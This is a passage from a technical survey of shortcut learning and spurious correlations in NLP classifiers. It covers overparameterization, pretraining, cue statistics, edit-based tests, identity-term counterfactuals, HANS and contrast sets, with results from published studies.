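The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the average activation further, whereas fine-tuning can change the activations. A random string planted once in a passage influenced fine-tuned models more than its effect on the activations would suggest, perhaps because the models learned to detect it, but the researchers could not establish the cause. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually made fine-tuned models rely more on it but had little effect on the probes.

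These results are preliminary. An AI system ran most of the experiments, nobody reviewed its code in detail, and the write-up gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. The training data in the main experiments also contained no counterexamples, whereas more than 40% of the Wikipedia comments with "gay" were harmless. When the researchers added counterexamples, the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the data.

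### Model size and memorization

Counterexamples help only if the model learns something general from them. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied when networks memorize them instead. An *overparameterized* model has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example. The team trained image classifiers of different sizes and gave each group equal total weight in the loss, so rare counterexamples counted for more. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where hair colour correlates with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit every training photograph had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower.

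A simulation by Sagawa and colleagues suggests why larger models did worse on the worst group. Of its 3,000 training examples, 300 contradicted the cue, and the intended feature was much noisier than the cue. With the noise levels they chose, the best rule based on the intended feature alone gets about 16% of examples wrong, so a model using it would have to memorize about 480 examples, while a model using the cue would have to memorize only the 300 counterexamples. When they made counterexamples as common as other examples, larger models no longer did worse on the worst group.

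They proved a version of this for linear models. Among all the solutions that fit the training data, training converges to the one with the smallest weights, and memorizing an example adds weight. If *n* is the number of training examples, *n*_min the number of counterexamples and σ² the variance of the noise that the model can use to memorize, then

- some solution that uses the cue and ignores the intended feature has squared weights of at most γ₁² + γ₂*n*_min/σ²;
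- every solution that ignores the cue has squared weights of at least γ₃*n*/σ².

The γs are constants. When counterexamples are a small enough share of the data, the cue is the cheaper solution.

Larger models did worse when the team reweighted the groups, but under ERM models of every size did badly on the worst group, so the result doesn't show that small models are safer in general. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) found that under ERM larger models did no worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained BERT models did better on MultiNLI. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size. *AGRO* (2022) reports that larger and better pretrained models raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI but left the gap between them unchanged.

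### What pretraining adds

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretraining on unlabeled text helps models learn from rare counterexamples to the word-overlap cue in NLI, rather than teaching them to ignore the cue outright. MultiNLI has about 393,000 training pairs, and in 727 of them every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail it. Pretrained models could generalize from these 727 pairs, while a model trained from scratch could not.

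| Model | MultiNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pretrained | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

To test the explanation, Tu and colleagues sorted the non-entailed training pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more, and once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to chance. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a comparable drop. The 6.4% was well over ten thousand pairs, so the models had presumably also learned from pairs with high but incomplete overlap.

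The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how hard they are. Quora Question Pairs, a dataset for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, has 247 non-matching pairs with identical words. But pretraining brought little or no improvement on PAWS, a test set of such pairs. In one pair, the first question is whether all dogs are smart or some can be dumb, and the second swaps "smart" and "dumb". Models trained directly on nearly 12,000 examples from each test set quickly reached 100% accuracy on HANS, whose sentences come from a few templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

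Counterexamples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs levelled off after about three passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS rose until about the tenth. An earlier team that trained BERT for fewer passes reported 53.8% on HANS, nearly nine points lower than the result from longer training. Developers who stop training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model learns from the counterexamples.

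### What happens to the word inside the model

Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied how fine-tuning changes a model's representation of a cue. They filtered Amazon reviews so that "book" went with praise and "movie" with criticism, and Civil Comments posts so that "people" went with toxicity. They fed each word in RoBERTa's vocabulary to the model by itself, recorded its representation as a list of numbers, and found the words with the most similar representations.

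Before fine-tuning, the neighbours of "movie" included "film" and "music"; afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbours of "people" changed from words like "women" and "citizens" to words like "idiots" and "stupidity". The model now represented these neutral words much like words that actually indicate the label, so they could affect its predictions in the same way. Its accuracy was 95.7% on the filtered reviews but 53.3% on reviews that contained the cue words without the artificial correlation. A model trained on unfiltered reviews scored 95.6% on the latter.

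Chew and colleagues quantified the movement with a *spurious score*, which measures how much fine-tuning changes the predicted class of a word's 100 nearest neighbours. "Movie" scored 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. "Film", which they had not tied to either label, scored 0.03 both times.

They saw the same movement for cues they had not planted. In a model trained on toxicity data, "Canada" moved away from the names of other countries and towards words such as "hypocrisy" and "stupid", while "gay" moved towards slurs and the names of other groups. But the original neighbours of "gay" included "beard", "bomb" and "wood", so a word's representation in isolation is only a rough guide to its meaning. Seeing this movement also does not prove that it causes the errors, although a regularization method that limits it reduced them.

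### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

Most text classifiers are *discriminative*: they learn *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label given the text. A *generative* classifier learns *P*(*x* | *y*), the probability of the text given a label, and chooses the label for which *P*(*x* | *y*)*P*(*y*) is largest. Li and colleagues argue that this avoids the loss of training signal described earlier, because a model that must predict every word of a comment still has more to learn after it can predict the label from the cue. In their measurements on CivilComments-WILDS, the gradients from majority examples and counterexamples stayed about equal in size and did not shrink.

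Most of their evidence comes from images. Their generative classifiers beat discriminative ones under distribution shift on all four image benchmarks. On Waterbirds, where the background is correlated with the type of bird, the generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 32.2% for empirical risk minimization (ERM). On CivilComments-WILDS, the only text benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 61.4%, but average accuracy fell from 90.6% to 79.8%.

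Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, tested the claim on text and reached the opposite conclusion. They began with artificial data in which a cue predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and compared a discriminative network with 17,410 parameters to a generative one with 18,440. The discriminative network learned a boundary that followed the intended feature, and it had higher average and worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data. Adding irrelevant inputs reduced the generative network's accuracy to near chance. Two small transformers, which differed only in how they processed and modelled the inputs, showed the same pattern. Kasa and colleagues explain that a generative model has to learn everything that goes with a label, including the cue, and then assigns low probability to examples without it.

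Li and colleagues had found the reverse on similar artificial data, but they used different methods, with linear discriminant analysis as the generative classifier and logistic regression as the discriminative one. Linear discriminant analysis assumes bell-shaped data, which suits the intended feature in that experiment, and Kasa and colleagues object that this gave it an unfair advantage. Even so, it did worse than logistic regression once Li and colleagues made the intended feature noisier. The artificial data therefore don't show that generative classifiers are generally better or worse than discriminative ones.

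Kasa and colleagues had a language model rewrite SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme training set, 90% of favourable sentences were in slang and 90% of unfavourable ones were Shakespearean. In the test set, they assigned the styles at random. Worst-group accuracy was near zero for a generative GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and about 0.27 for BERT. The paper gives both an overall accuracy of about 0.90, but that figure cannot come from a test set with four equal groups, since a model that fails completely on one of them can score at most 0.75. It presumably reflects data in which style still matched sentiment.

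BERT and GPT-2 differ in how they read text, in pretraining and in size, so this gap cannot show that generative classification caused the failure. The CivilComments-WILDS experiment includes a closer comparison. One version of GPT-2 received the label before the text and worked as a generative classifier. Another received the label after the text and predicted it as the next word. The table gives worst-group accuracies, with models trained from scratch in the first three columns.

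| Model | 3.3M parameters | 30.3M | 120.4M | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The smallest generative model's average accuracy of 88.6% and weighted F1 score of 0.833 are what a classifier would get by labeling every comment non-toxic, so its worst-group accuracy of zero is not evidence of a shortcut. At the other sizes, putting the label last raised worst-group accuracy by 8 to 26 points.

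Li and colleagues made nearly the same comparison on the same benchmark, using one architecture at one size, and got the opposite result. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% for the generative classifier, which puts the label first, and 35.4% with the label last. The likely reason is that Li and colleagues chose their final models by balanced accuracy, while Kasa and colleagues used a weighted F1 score, which gives most of the weight to the much larger non-toxic class. A model that flags comments more readily does better on groups of toxic comments and worse on average, whether or not it uses identity terms. Li and colleagues' generative classifier was right on 79.8% of comments overall, less than the 88.6% it would have scored by never flagging anything. To find out whether the generative method itself reduces reliance on identity terms, researchers would need to compare the two kinds of model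 when both flag the same share of comments.

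## Finding shortcuts and checking that a model uses them

Knowing what makes a cue easy to learn does not settle whether a particular classifier has learned it. To find out, researchers go through up to five steps:

1. List candidate cues.
2. Test whether each cue goes with a label in the training data more often than chance would explain.
3. Check whether the model makes extra errors where the cue points to the wrong label.
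4. Edit the cue out of some texts without changing their correct label.
5. Measure how far the model's predictions move.

Listing and counting cues requires only the dataset. Everything after that also requires the trained model.

### Measuring the link between a word and a label

The simplest candidates are single words. For "gay" in the 127,820 Wikipedia comments, the published percentages imply roughly these counts:

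| | Toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 368 | 271 |
| Does not contain "gay" | 11,903 | 115,278 |

*Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI = log₂ [P(word, label) / (P(word) × P(label))] = log₂ (0.03 / 0.005) = log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits.

A PMI of zero means no link, and each extra bit doubles the ratio. The *odds ratio* divides the odds that a comment with the word is toxic by the odds for a comment without it. Here it is (368 / 271) / (11,903 / 115,278), or about 13. Unlike PMI, the odds ratio stays the same if collectors add more toxic comments of the same kind, so it is better for comparing datasets with different shares of toxic text.

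Neither number reflects how much evidence there is. A word that occurs once, in a toxic comment, has a PMI of 3.4 bits, higher than that of "gay". Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this in SNLI by adding 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the PMI of rare words towards zero. Gardner and colleagues instead used a *z-test*:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and the label were unrelated. For "gay", p̂ is 0.576, p₀ is 0.096 and n is about 640, so z ≈ 41, which means the observed share is about 41 standard errors above the expected one.

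With thousands of words to test, some will have a high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in SNLI's vocabulary. This *Bonferroni correction* raises the z threshold to about 5. Four of the Wikipedia terms compare roughly as follows.

| Word | Comments with the word | PMI (bits) | Odds ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 640 | 2.6 | 13 | 41 |
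| queer | 77 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 11 |
| muslim | 128 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| white | 895 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

"Gay" and "queer" have similar PMIs, but the evidence for "gay" is far stronger. "Muslim" would miss the threshold in a search through 28,000 words. It would narrowly pass if researchers tested only the 51 identity terms that Dixon and colleagues listed, because the threshold would drop to about 3.5. Testing a short list of suspected words can therefore find weaker cues than a blind search, but only if the list includes the right words.

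The choice of p₀ also matters. Gardner and colleagues hold that no single word should predict the label, so with two labels they set p₀ to one half. This lowers the z for "gay" from 41 to 3.8, because comments containing the word are split fairly evenly between toxic and harmless. Their p₀ matches the base rate when a dataset has equal numbers of each label, as SNLI roughly does. When only a tenth of the comments are toxic, the two values differ greatly, and the base rate is more useful.

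A high z also doesn't mean that a link is strong. If two labels are equally common, a word that occurs 100 times reaches a z of 5 when it appears with one label 75% of the time, while a word that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. "For" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label in SNLI. To see whether models pick up such mild correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI one word at a time, with nothing else in the premise or hypothesis. The model's average probability for a label was higher for the 50 words with the highest z for that label than for the 50 with the lowest, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, so these figures may not hold for full sentences.

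### Hiding part of the input

Researchers can also look for cues without listing them. A *partial-input baseline* is a classifier that receives only part of each example, too little to determine the correct label. The hypothesis-only classifier that scored 67% on SNLI is a partial-input baseline. It can use every cue in the hypotheses at once, so it is a quick way to check a new dataset. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) describes such a check on NLI data written by language models. A BERT model trained only on the hypotheses written by SNLI's crowd workers scored 72% on SNLI's test set and 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses. GPT-4 apparently reproduced many of the crowd workers' cues and made them more reliable.

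A high score shows that cues exist, but not that a model with access to the whole input relies on them. Gururangan and colleagues divided the NLI test sets into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only the hypothesis, and in the same way as their classifier, would have scored zero on the hard part, so the full models must have used the premise considerably. Some of the gap may also be due to hard examples being more difficult for reasons other than the missing cues.

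In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this more directly by taking examples that a partial-input baseline labeled correctly and editing the context so that the correct label changed. A full model that ignored the context would keep giving the old label. Their models generally followed the new context, even though the rest of the input still pointed strongly to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers a wider range of tasks and datasets and reports that some full models did rely on partial inputs, depending on the task and the data.

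A low score from a classifier that sees only part of the input does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) shows this by planting one code word in the premise and one in the hypothesis. Nine combinations of code words stand for the three labels, three for each, and no single code word reveals the label. On a dataset containing only these combinations, a premise-only or hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, while a model that reads both can score 100% without understanding either sentence. Word overlap is a naturally occurring cue of this kind, because detecting it requires both sentences.

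Reasoning models complicate the test further because they can sometimes infer the missing part of the input. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines 12 such models on multiple-choice questions with only the answer options shown. Some relied on shallow patterns, for example by picking the one item that did not belong in a kitchen. Others recalled relevant facts or eliminated options. A good score without the question is therefore weaker evidence that a reasoning model uses a shallow cue than it is for a simple classifier.

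Once researchers have found a cue in a test set, they can measure how much it inflates each model's score. In *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark of deductive reasoning, a simple rule based only on the query separates the items whose answer is "Uncertain" from the rest with 84.6% accuracy. On items where this shortcut could not help, GPT-5.5's lead over the older Llama3-70B widened from 24.2 to 34.1 points, because the cue had helped the weaker models most.

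### Writing cues as programs

Word counts miss cues that involve length, overlap or combinations of words, and partial-input baselines do not identify individual cues. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to find such cues and then check whether a model uses them. They gave GPT-4o a balanced sample of 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs, without labels, in batches of 40. They asked it for recurring surface patterns that were not needed for the task, each with a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair. One test returns true when the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise.

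A second model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. The code then did all the counting, because language models are less reliable at it. In a trial with ten patterns, Qwen3-32B's judgement of whether a pattern was present agreed with the code 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% for patterns that combined several conditions. Removing duplicates and broken tests reduced the candidates from 625 to 172 for MultiNLI and from 1,695 to 223 for CivilComments-WILDS.

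Ravuru and Srivastava then tested each cue against each label with *Fisher's exact test*. Suppose that K of N examples have the label and n contain the cue. If the two are unrelated, the probability that exactly k examples have both is

C(K, k) × C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the total probability of an overlap at least as extreme as the observed one. The z-test approximates this calculation and becomes unreliable for rare cues, whereas Fisher's test is exact at any size.

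With 172 cues and three labels, there were 516 tests. A Bonferroni correction that limits the chance of even one false finding to 5% would require a p-value below about 0.0001. The pair used the more lenient *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.05 / m, and accepts everything up to that point. This limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, which makes more sense for a search that later steps will check anyway.

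A cue also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, and it had to pass again on the 30% of examples that Ravuru and Srivastava had set aside. They then merged cues that tended to occur together and ranked the remaining cues by odds ratio, by how many of the label's examples contained the cue, and by how often the cue predicted the label correctly. They kept the top ten for each task.

Some shortcuts don't fit this format. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of restaurant reviews in which mentions of food usually accompany praise. A model that has learned this link may classify a review as favourable because it mentions "Thai steak", even if those words never occurred in training. Because no list of words covers every dish, Zhou, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the concepts in each text. Its labels for one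 concept matched human labels 90.4% of the time, but such judgements are harder to reproduce exactly than the result of running a line of code. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that UNMASK cannot find cues based on topic, style or meaning.

### Screening the errors

If a model relies on a cue, it should make more errors where the cue is misleading. For the word "gay", that means flagging harmless comments with the word more often than harmless comments without it. In general, the screen compares

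P(model predicts the suspect label | cue present, another label correct)

with the same rate when the cue is absent. The comparison is cheap because it uses existing examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava ran it before paying for any edits. On MultiNLI and CivilComments-WILDS, though, it eliminated nothing: all ten cues passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

A higher error rate also does not prove that the cue caused the errors. Harmless comments that mention gay people may be angrier or more ambiguous than other harmless comments. The same problem arises in the concept study, which measures how much a concept's presence raises accuracy on favourable texts, minus how much it raises accuracy on unfavourable ones. A positive value means that the concept goes with favourable predictions. For film reviews that mention music, a small relative of BERT had a value of 12.1 points. The researchers then removed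 every unfavourable review that mentioned music from the training data, so that all the remaining music reviews were favourable, but the value fell to 8.3. The equivalent removals for acting and comedy raised the value, as expected. The music figure therefore probably reflects something about those reviews besides the training correlation.

### Editing the cue out

Edits get around this problem by comparing a text with a nearly identical version of itself. For each cue, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite examples so that the cue disappeared but the correct label stayed the same. The cue's own code confirmed that it was gone. Qwen3-32B then labeled the new text without knowing the intended answer, and GPT-4o tried again if the label had changed. For each accepted pair, they computed

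Δp = P(suspect label | edited text) − P(suspect label | original text).

A negative value means the model became less confident in the suspect label once the cue was removed. A cue counted as used if average confidence fell by more than three percentage points and a paired t-test gave a p-value below 0.01. The table has the results for MultiNLI, where the suspect label is the one the cue predicts.

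| Cue | Suspect label | Odds ratio | Change for BERT (points) | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Over 40% of the pair's distinct words shared | entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
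| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | yes | yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative ones in only one | contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | yes | no |
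| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | no | no |

By this test, BERT uses nine of the ten cues and RoBERTa uses six. A cue's odds ratio is a poor guide to the size of its effect. The three overlap cues have some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects, perhaps because they are so common. In 88.5% of entailed pairs, the sentences share more than two words, while the cue with an odds ratio of 10 occurs in only 1% of contradictions.

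The result for that last cue is best read as inconclusive, although the table suggests a firmer verdict. BERT's probability for contradiction fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the cues counted as used. But only 27 distinct examples remained after editing, and Ravuru and Srivastava put the chance of detecting an effect of that size at 34%. They would have needed about 120 examples for an 80% chance at their own significance level. Nearly every pair with this cue also has opposing absolute words, a cue that BERT does use.

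### How far to trust the edits

One published edit shows how hard it is to remove a cue. The premise states that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis denies this with "neither" and "no one", and the edited one with "cannot" and "unknown". The instructions forbade replacing a cue with a synonym, but the edit passed because the code that detects negation lists "can't" but not "cannot". If BERT reacts to "cannot" the same way it reacts to "can't", edits like this one make its reliance on negation look smaller than it is.

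Other errors exaggerate the effect, because some edits change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits by hand and found that the correct label was unchanged in 49 of 50 comments and 45 of 50 NLI pairs. The five NLI failures were borderline, as when "never" became "rarely". But if a model correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 80 points on 10% of the pairs, the average would fall by 8 points without any shortcut, about as much as for the contradiction cues in the table. RoBERTa's results suggest that changed labels do not explain the whole effect, because RoBERTa received the same edits and hardly reacted to three of the cues.

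Ravuru and Srivastava also usually removed all the cues in a text at once and credited the whole change to each cue, so every figure is an upper limit on what one cue contributes. On CivilComments-WILDS, all ten cues passed when removed together. When GPT-4o removed one cue at a time and left the others in place, every cue except interjections still passed for BERT.

Six of the ten CivilComments cues contain identity terms. They cover six of the benchmark's eight identity categories, all but *male* and *female*, although GPT-4o had no access to the identity labels. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults and covered none of the categories. Single-word statistics rank insults first because insults predict toxicity better than identity terms do, so listing the strongest cues is a poor way to find spurious ones.

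The effects were much larger on CivilComments than in NLI. Removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 48 points on average. A probability can only fall that far if it starts high, so most of the original comments must have been classified as toxic by BERT. In such comments, the identity term may be part of the attack, and removing it may make the comment milder even if it is still toxic. The result is good evidence that the model responds to identity terms, but it does not show how often the model wrongly flags harmless comments that contain them.

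The largest drop, 67 points, came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which a toxicity classifier is supposed to use. In film reviews, words such as "excellent" and "worst" passed the statistical tests, with average odds ratios of about 5, but BERT used none of the five cues that Ravuru and Srivastava could test on SST-2 and none of the eight on IMDB, a set of longer reviews. The average change was less than one point. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the edits filter out legitimate cues. A simpler explanation is that a favourable review remains favourable without the word "excellent", and BERT can classify it from the rest of the text. The same procedure flags "idiot" as a shortcut, so it cannot separate legitimate cues from spurious ones.

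A full run of the search on MultiNLI cost only about $10, and an open model in place of GPT-4o found the same main types of cue: overlap, negation and length. The approach also works beyond ordinary classifiers. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies it to language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. Its edits move a cue but leave the agent's error in place, so any change in the model's verdict comes from the cue.

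### Swapping one identity for another

For identity terms there is an older and simpler test, which replaces one group with another. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, trained a toxicity classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98. With "straight" in place of "gay", the score was 0.02, and with "Jewish", "Muslim" and "Christian" it was 0.28, 0.46 and 0.04. They define the *counterfactual token fairness gap* of a text *x* as the average absolute change in the score *f* over all the swaps *x*′:

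gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|.

Over these four swaps, the gap for "Some people are gay" is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. Across 35 identity terms, the average gap for short, harmless comments from another forum was 0.14. The gap uses absolute values so that increases and decreases do not cancel out, but it therefore does not show which groups the model treats worse.

The test assumes that a swap doesn't change the correct label, which is not always true. Changing "That's so gay" to "That's so straight", for example, removes the insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals* and mostly avoid them by testing only harmless comments, since a toxic comment's label is more likely to depend on the group it attacks. But changing "black power" to "white power" can still make a harmless comment toxic. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation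 of Social Group Counterfactuals* raises the same objection for hate speech, because some rhetoric is hateful only when it is about a certain group.

A swap also cannot detect a model that raises its score equally for every identity, because the swapped text still mentions one. Detecting that requires removing the mention. Garg and colleagues built such a model by replacing every identity term on their list with the same placeholder. Its gap was zero, yet it scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61.

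In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of removing references to Islam from 200 harmless Civil Comments posts. They counted an edit as good if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, and kept the label and most of the meaning. Deleting words on a list worked for only 33% of the posts, because it often left broken sentences. Replacing those words with Christian terms worked for 84.5%, and having a large language model rewrite the posts worked for 62.3%. But swapping words from a list did much worse on other topics. Only 35% of swaps worked for posts about transgender people, partly because people rarely write "cisgender athletes" unless the subject is transgender athletes.

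They then gave the good edits to Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity tool. Its scores fell by 0.08 on average when a post about Islam became one about Christianity, by 0.15 after the language model's rewrites, and by 0.17 after deletion. Fryer and colleagues suggest that Perspective may treat all mentions of religion as somewhat toxic, which a swap between religions would not reveal. Deletion worked mainly on the simpler sentences, so the averages come from different sets of posts, and the edits alone may not explain the difference. All three methods still lowered the scores of posts that at least 90% of annotators had considered harmless.

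## Building a test set and choosing the measure

Editing a text can show that a prediction depends on a cue, but counting the mistakes this causes requires a test set. An ordinary test set is a poor choice because the cue points to the correct label in most of its texts. It also makes models that rely on the cue hard to distinguish from models that are bad at the task. Telling them apart requires enough texts for every combination of cue and label. For example, a toxicity classifier that cannot recognize insults misses toxic comments with or without the word "gay". A classifier that treats "gay" as an insult fails mainly on harmless comments that contain the word, and does unusually well on toxic ones that contain it.

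### Filled-in templates

The easiest way to get every combination is to generate the sentences. Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence frames and filled the gap in each with identity terms from their list, which gave 77,000 phrases, half of them toxic. "I hate all ___" is toxic with any of the terms, and "___ people are just like everyone else" is harmless with any of them, so nobody had to label the phrases one by one. Because the terms share the same frames, a difference in how a classifier scores two terms cannot come from the surrounding words.

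Templates are short and blunt, though, and they cover only the terms that somebody thought to list. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), by mostly the same team at Jigsaw, used real comments that people had labeled by the groups they were about. The raters could recognize phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a list of identity terms would miss. The team then tested two versions of Perspective on both the templates and the real comments. The groups with the worst results on templates also tended to have the worst results on real comments, but performance on real comments was lower and varied more between groups. Templates are therefore good for exposing a large error tied to one word, but a good result on them is only weak evidence that a model handles longer or subtler comments well.

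### Reversing the cue: HANS

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used templates to build HANS, an NLI test set on which guessing from word overlap fails. They suspected that models follow one of three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one before it. For each rule, they counted how many MultiNLI training pairs fit it and how many contradict it.

| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Premise and hypothesis for which this fails | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict |
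|---|---|---|---|
| made only of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 counterexamples teach less than they might. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation. (Tu and colleagues' higher count of 727 presumably reflects a looser way of matching words.)

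For each of the three rules, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd, and used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MultiNLI in every construction the templates needed. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because it was often unclear whether a pair was neutral or contradictory. If a model was trained on three labels, both neutral and contradiction count as non-entailment.

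Averaged over the templates, BERT scored 98% on the entailed pairs and 12% on the others, or about 55% overall. A model that guessed would have a similar total, but would score about 50% on each half. A model that never predicted entailment would total 50%, with zero on the entailed half and 100% on the other. An overall HANS score is therefore hard to interpret unless the two halves are reported separately. Scores also vary between templates within each half. BERT was right on 39% of the non-entailed pairs built on "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swapped subject and object.

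Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain BERT's errors on HANS. Three linguists averaged 97%. Crowd workers averaged 76%, lower than the 92% an earlier study had found for MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so they were not following the rules of thumb. BERT also seems to have had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had shown that the same model could match verbs to their subjects, and it did very well on HANS once McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar pairs to its training data.

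That last result also limits how HANS can be used. Another run left entailed passive sentences out of the added data but kept non-entailed ones, and BERT then got every entailed passive wrong. It had apparently learned that passives are never entailed. A high score from a model trained on HANS-like sentences may therefore reflect familiarity with the templates.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed starting from existing test examples instead. An expert makes a small change that reverses the correct label but keeps most of the text, including any cues. The edits in UNMASK do the opposite, removing the cue and keeping the label. In a toxicity test, "My gay neighbours are lovely" might become "My gay neighbours are disgusting". A model that relies on "gay" would tend to give both sentences the same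 label.

An original and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model's *consistency* is the share of sets in which it gets every example right. For the IMDB film reviews, each set has one original and one edited review. BERT scored 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edits, with a consistency of 77.8%. That is about as low as these accuracies allow, since the model must get both versions right in at least 93.8 + 84.2 − 100 = 78.0% of pairs. (The measured consistency is slightly below this minimum, perhaps because the 93.8% covers more reviews.) BERT therefore almost never got both versions wrong. In the remaining 22% of pairs, it got only one version right because it gave both the same label, although the edit had reversed the correct one.

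Across ten datasets, model scores were 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples than on the original tests. To check whether the edited examples were simply harder, members of the team answered questions that others had written. Their accuracy on film reviews barely changed, from 94.3% to 93.9%. On Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, their score fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so harder questions probably caused part of the model's drop there.

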